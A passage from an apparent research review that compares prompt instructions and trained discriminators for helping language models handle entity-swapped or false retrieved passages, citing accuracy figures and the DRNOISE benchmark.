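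The shorter instruction may hurt performance on clean passages less than the five steps do, but the clean-passage comparison covers only the five steps and the plain prompt. The instruction gained 21 points on entity swaps, but anyone deciding whether to add it to a prompt also needs to know its effect on clean passages.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests whether a recent model does better with a trained detector's verdict than with an instruction alone, a comparison Hong and colleagues made with GPT-3.5. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* comes closest, but its detector was a prompted model and its reader models were small. Someone may have run the comparison elsewhere, but without it there is no good estimate of how much a discriminator would help a current model.

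An instruction already brings Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.3% on entity swaps, and the discriminator would have to improve on that. The five steps reached 88.0% on the same passages, so there is some room for improvement. The discriminator's larger advantage could be on clean passages, because it would leave most of them unflagged at a false-positive rate of about 1%, whereas an instruction applies to every question.

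A discriminator like Hong and colleagues' would probably do badly on the false summaries in *DRNOISE*. People wrote the summaries, so they contain no traces of a swap, and the companies are invented, so no model has background knowledge to check them against. A classifier that reads one passage at a time would have almost no evidence that a summary is false, whereas an agent can look up the delivery records if its prompt gets it to keep searching.
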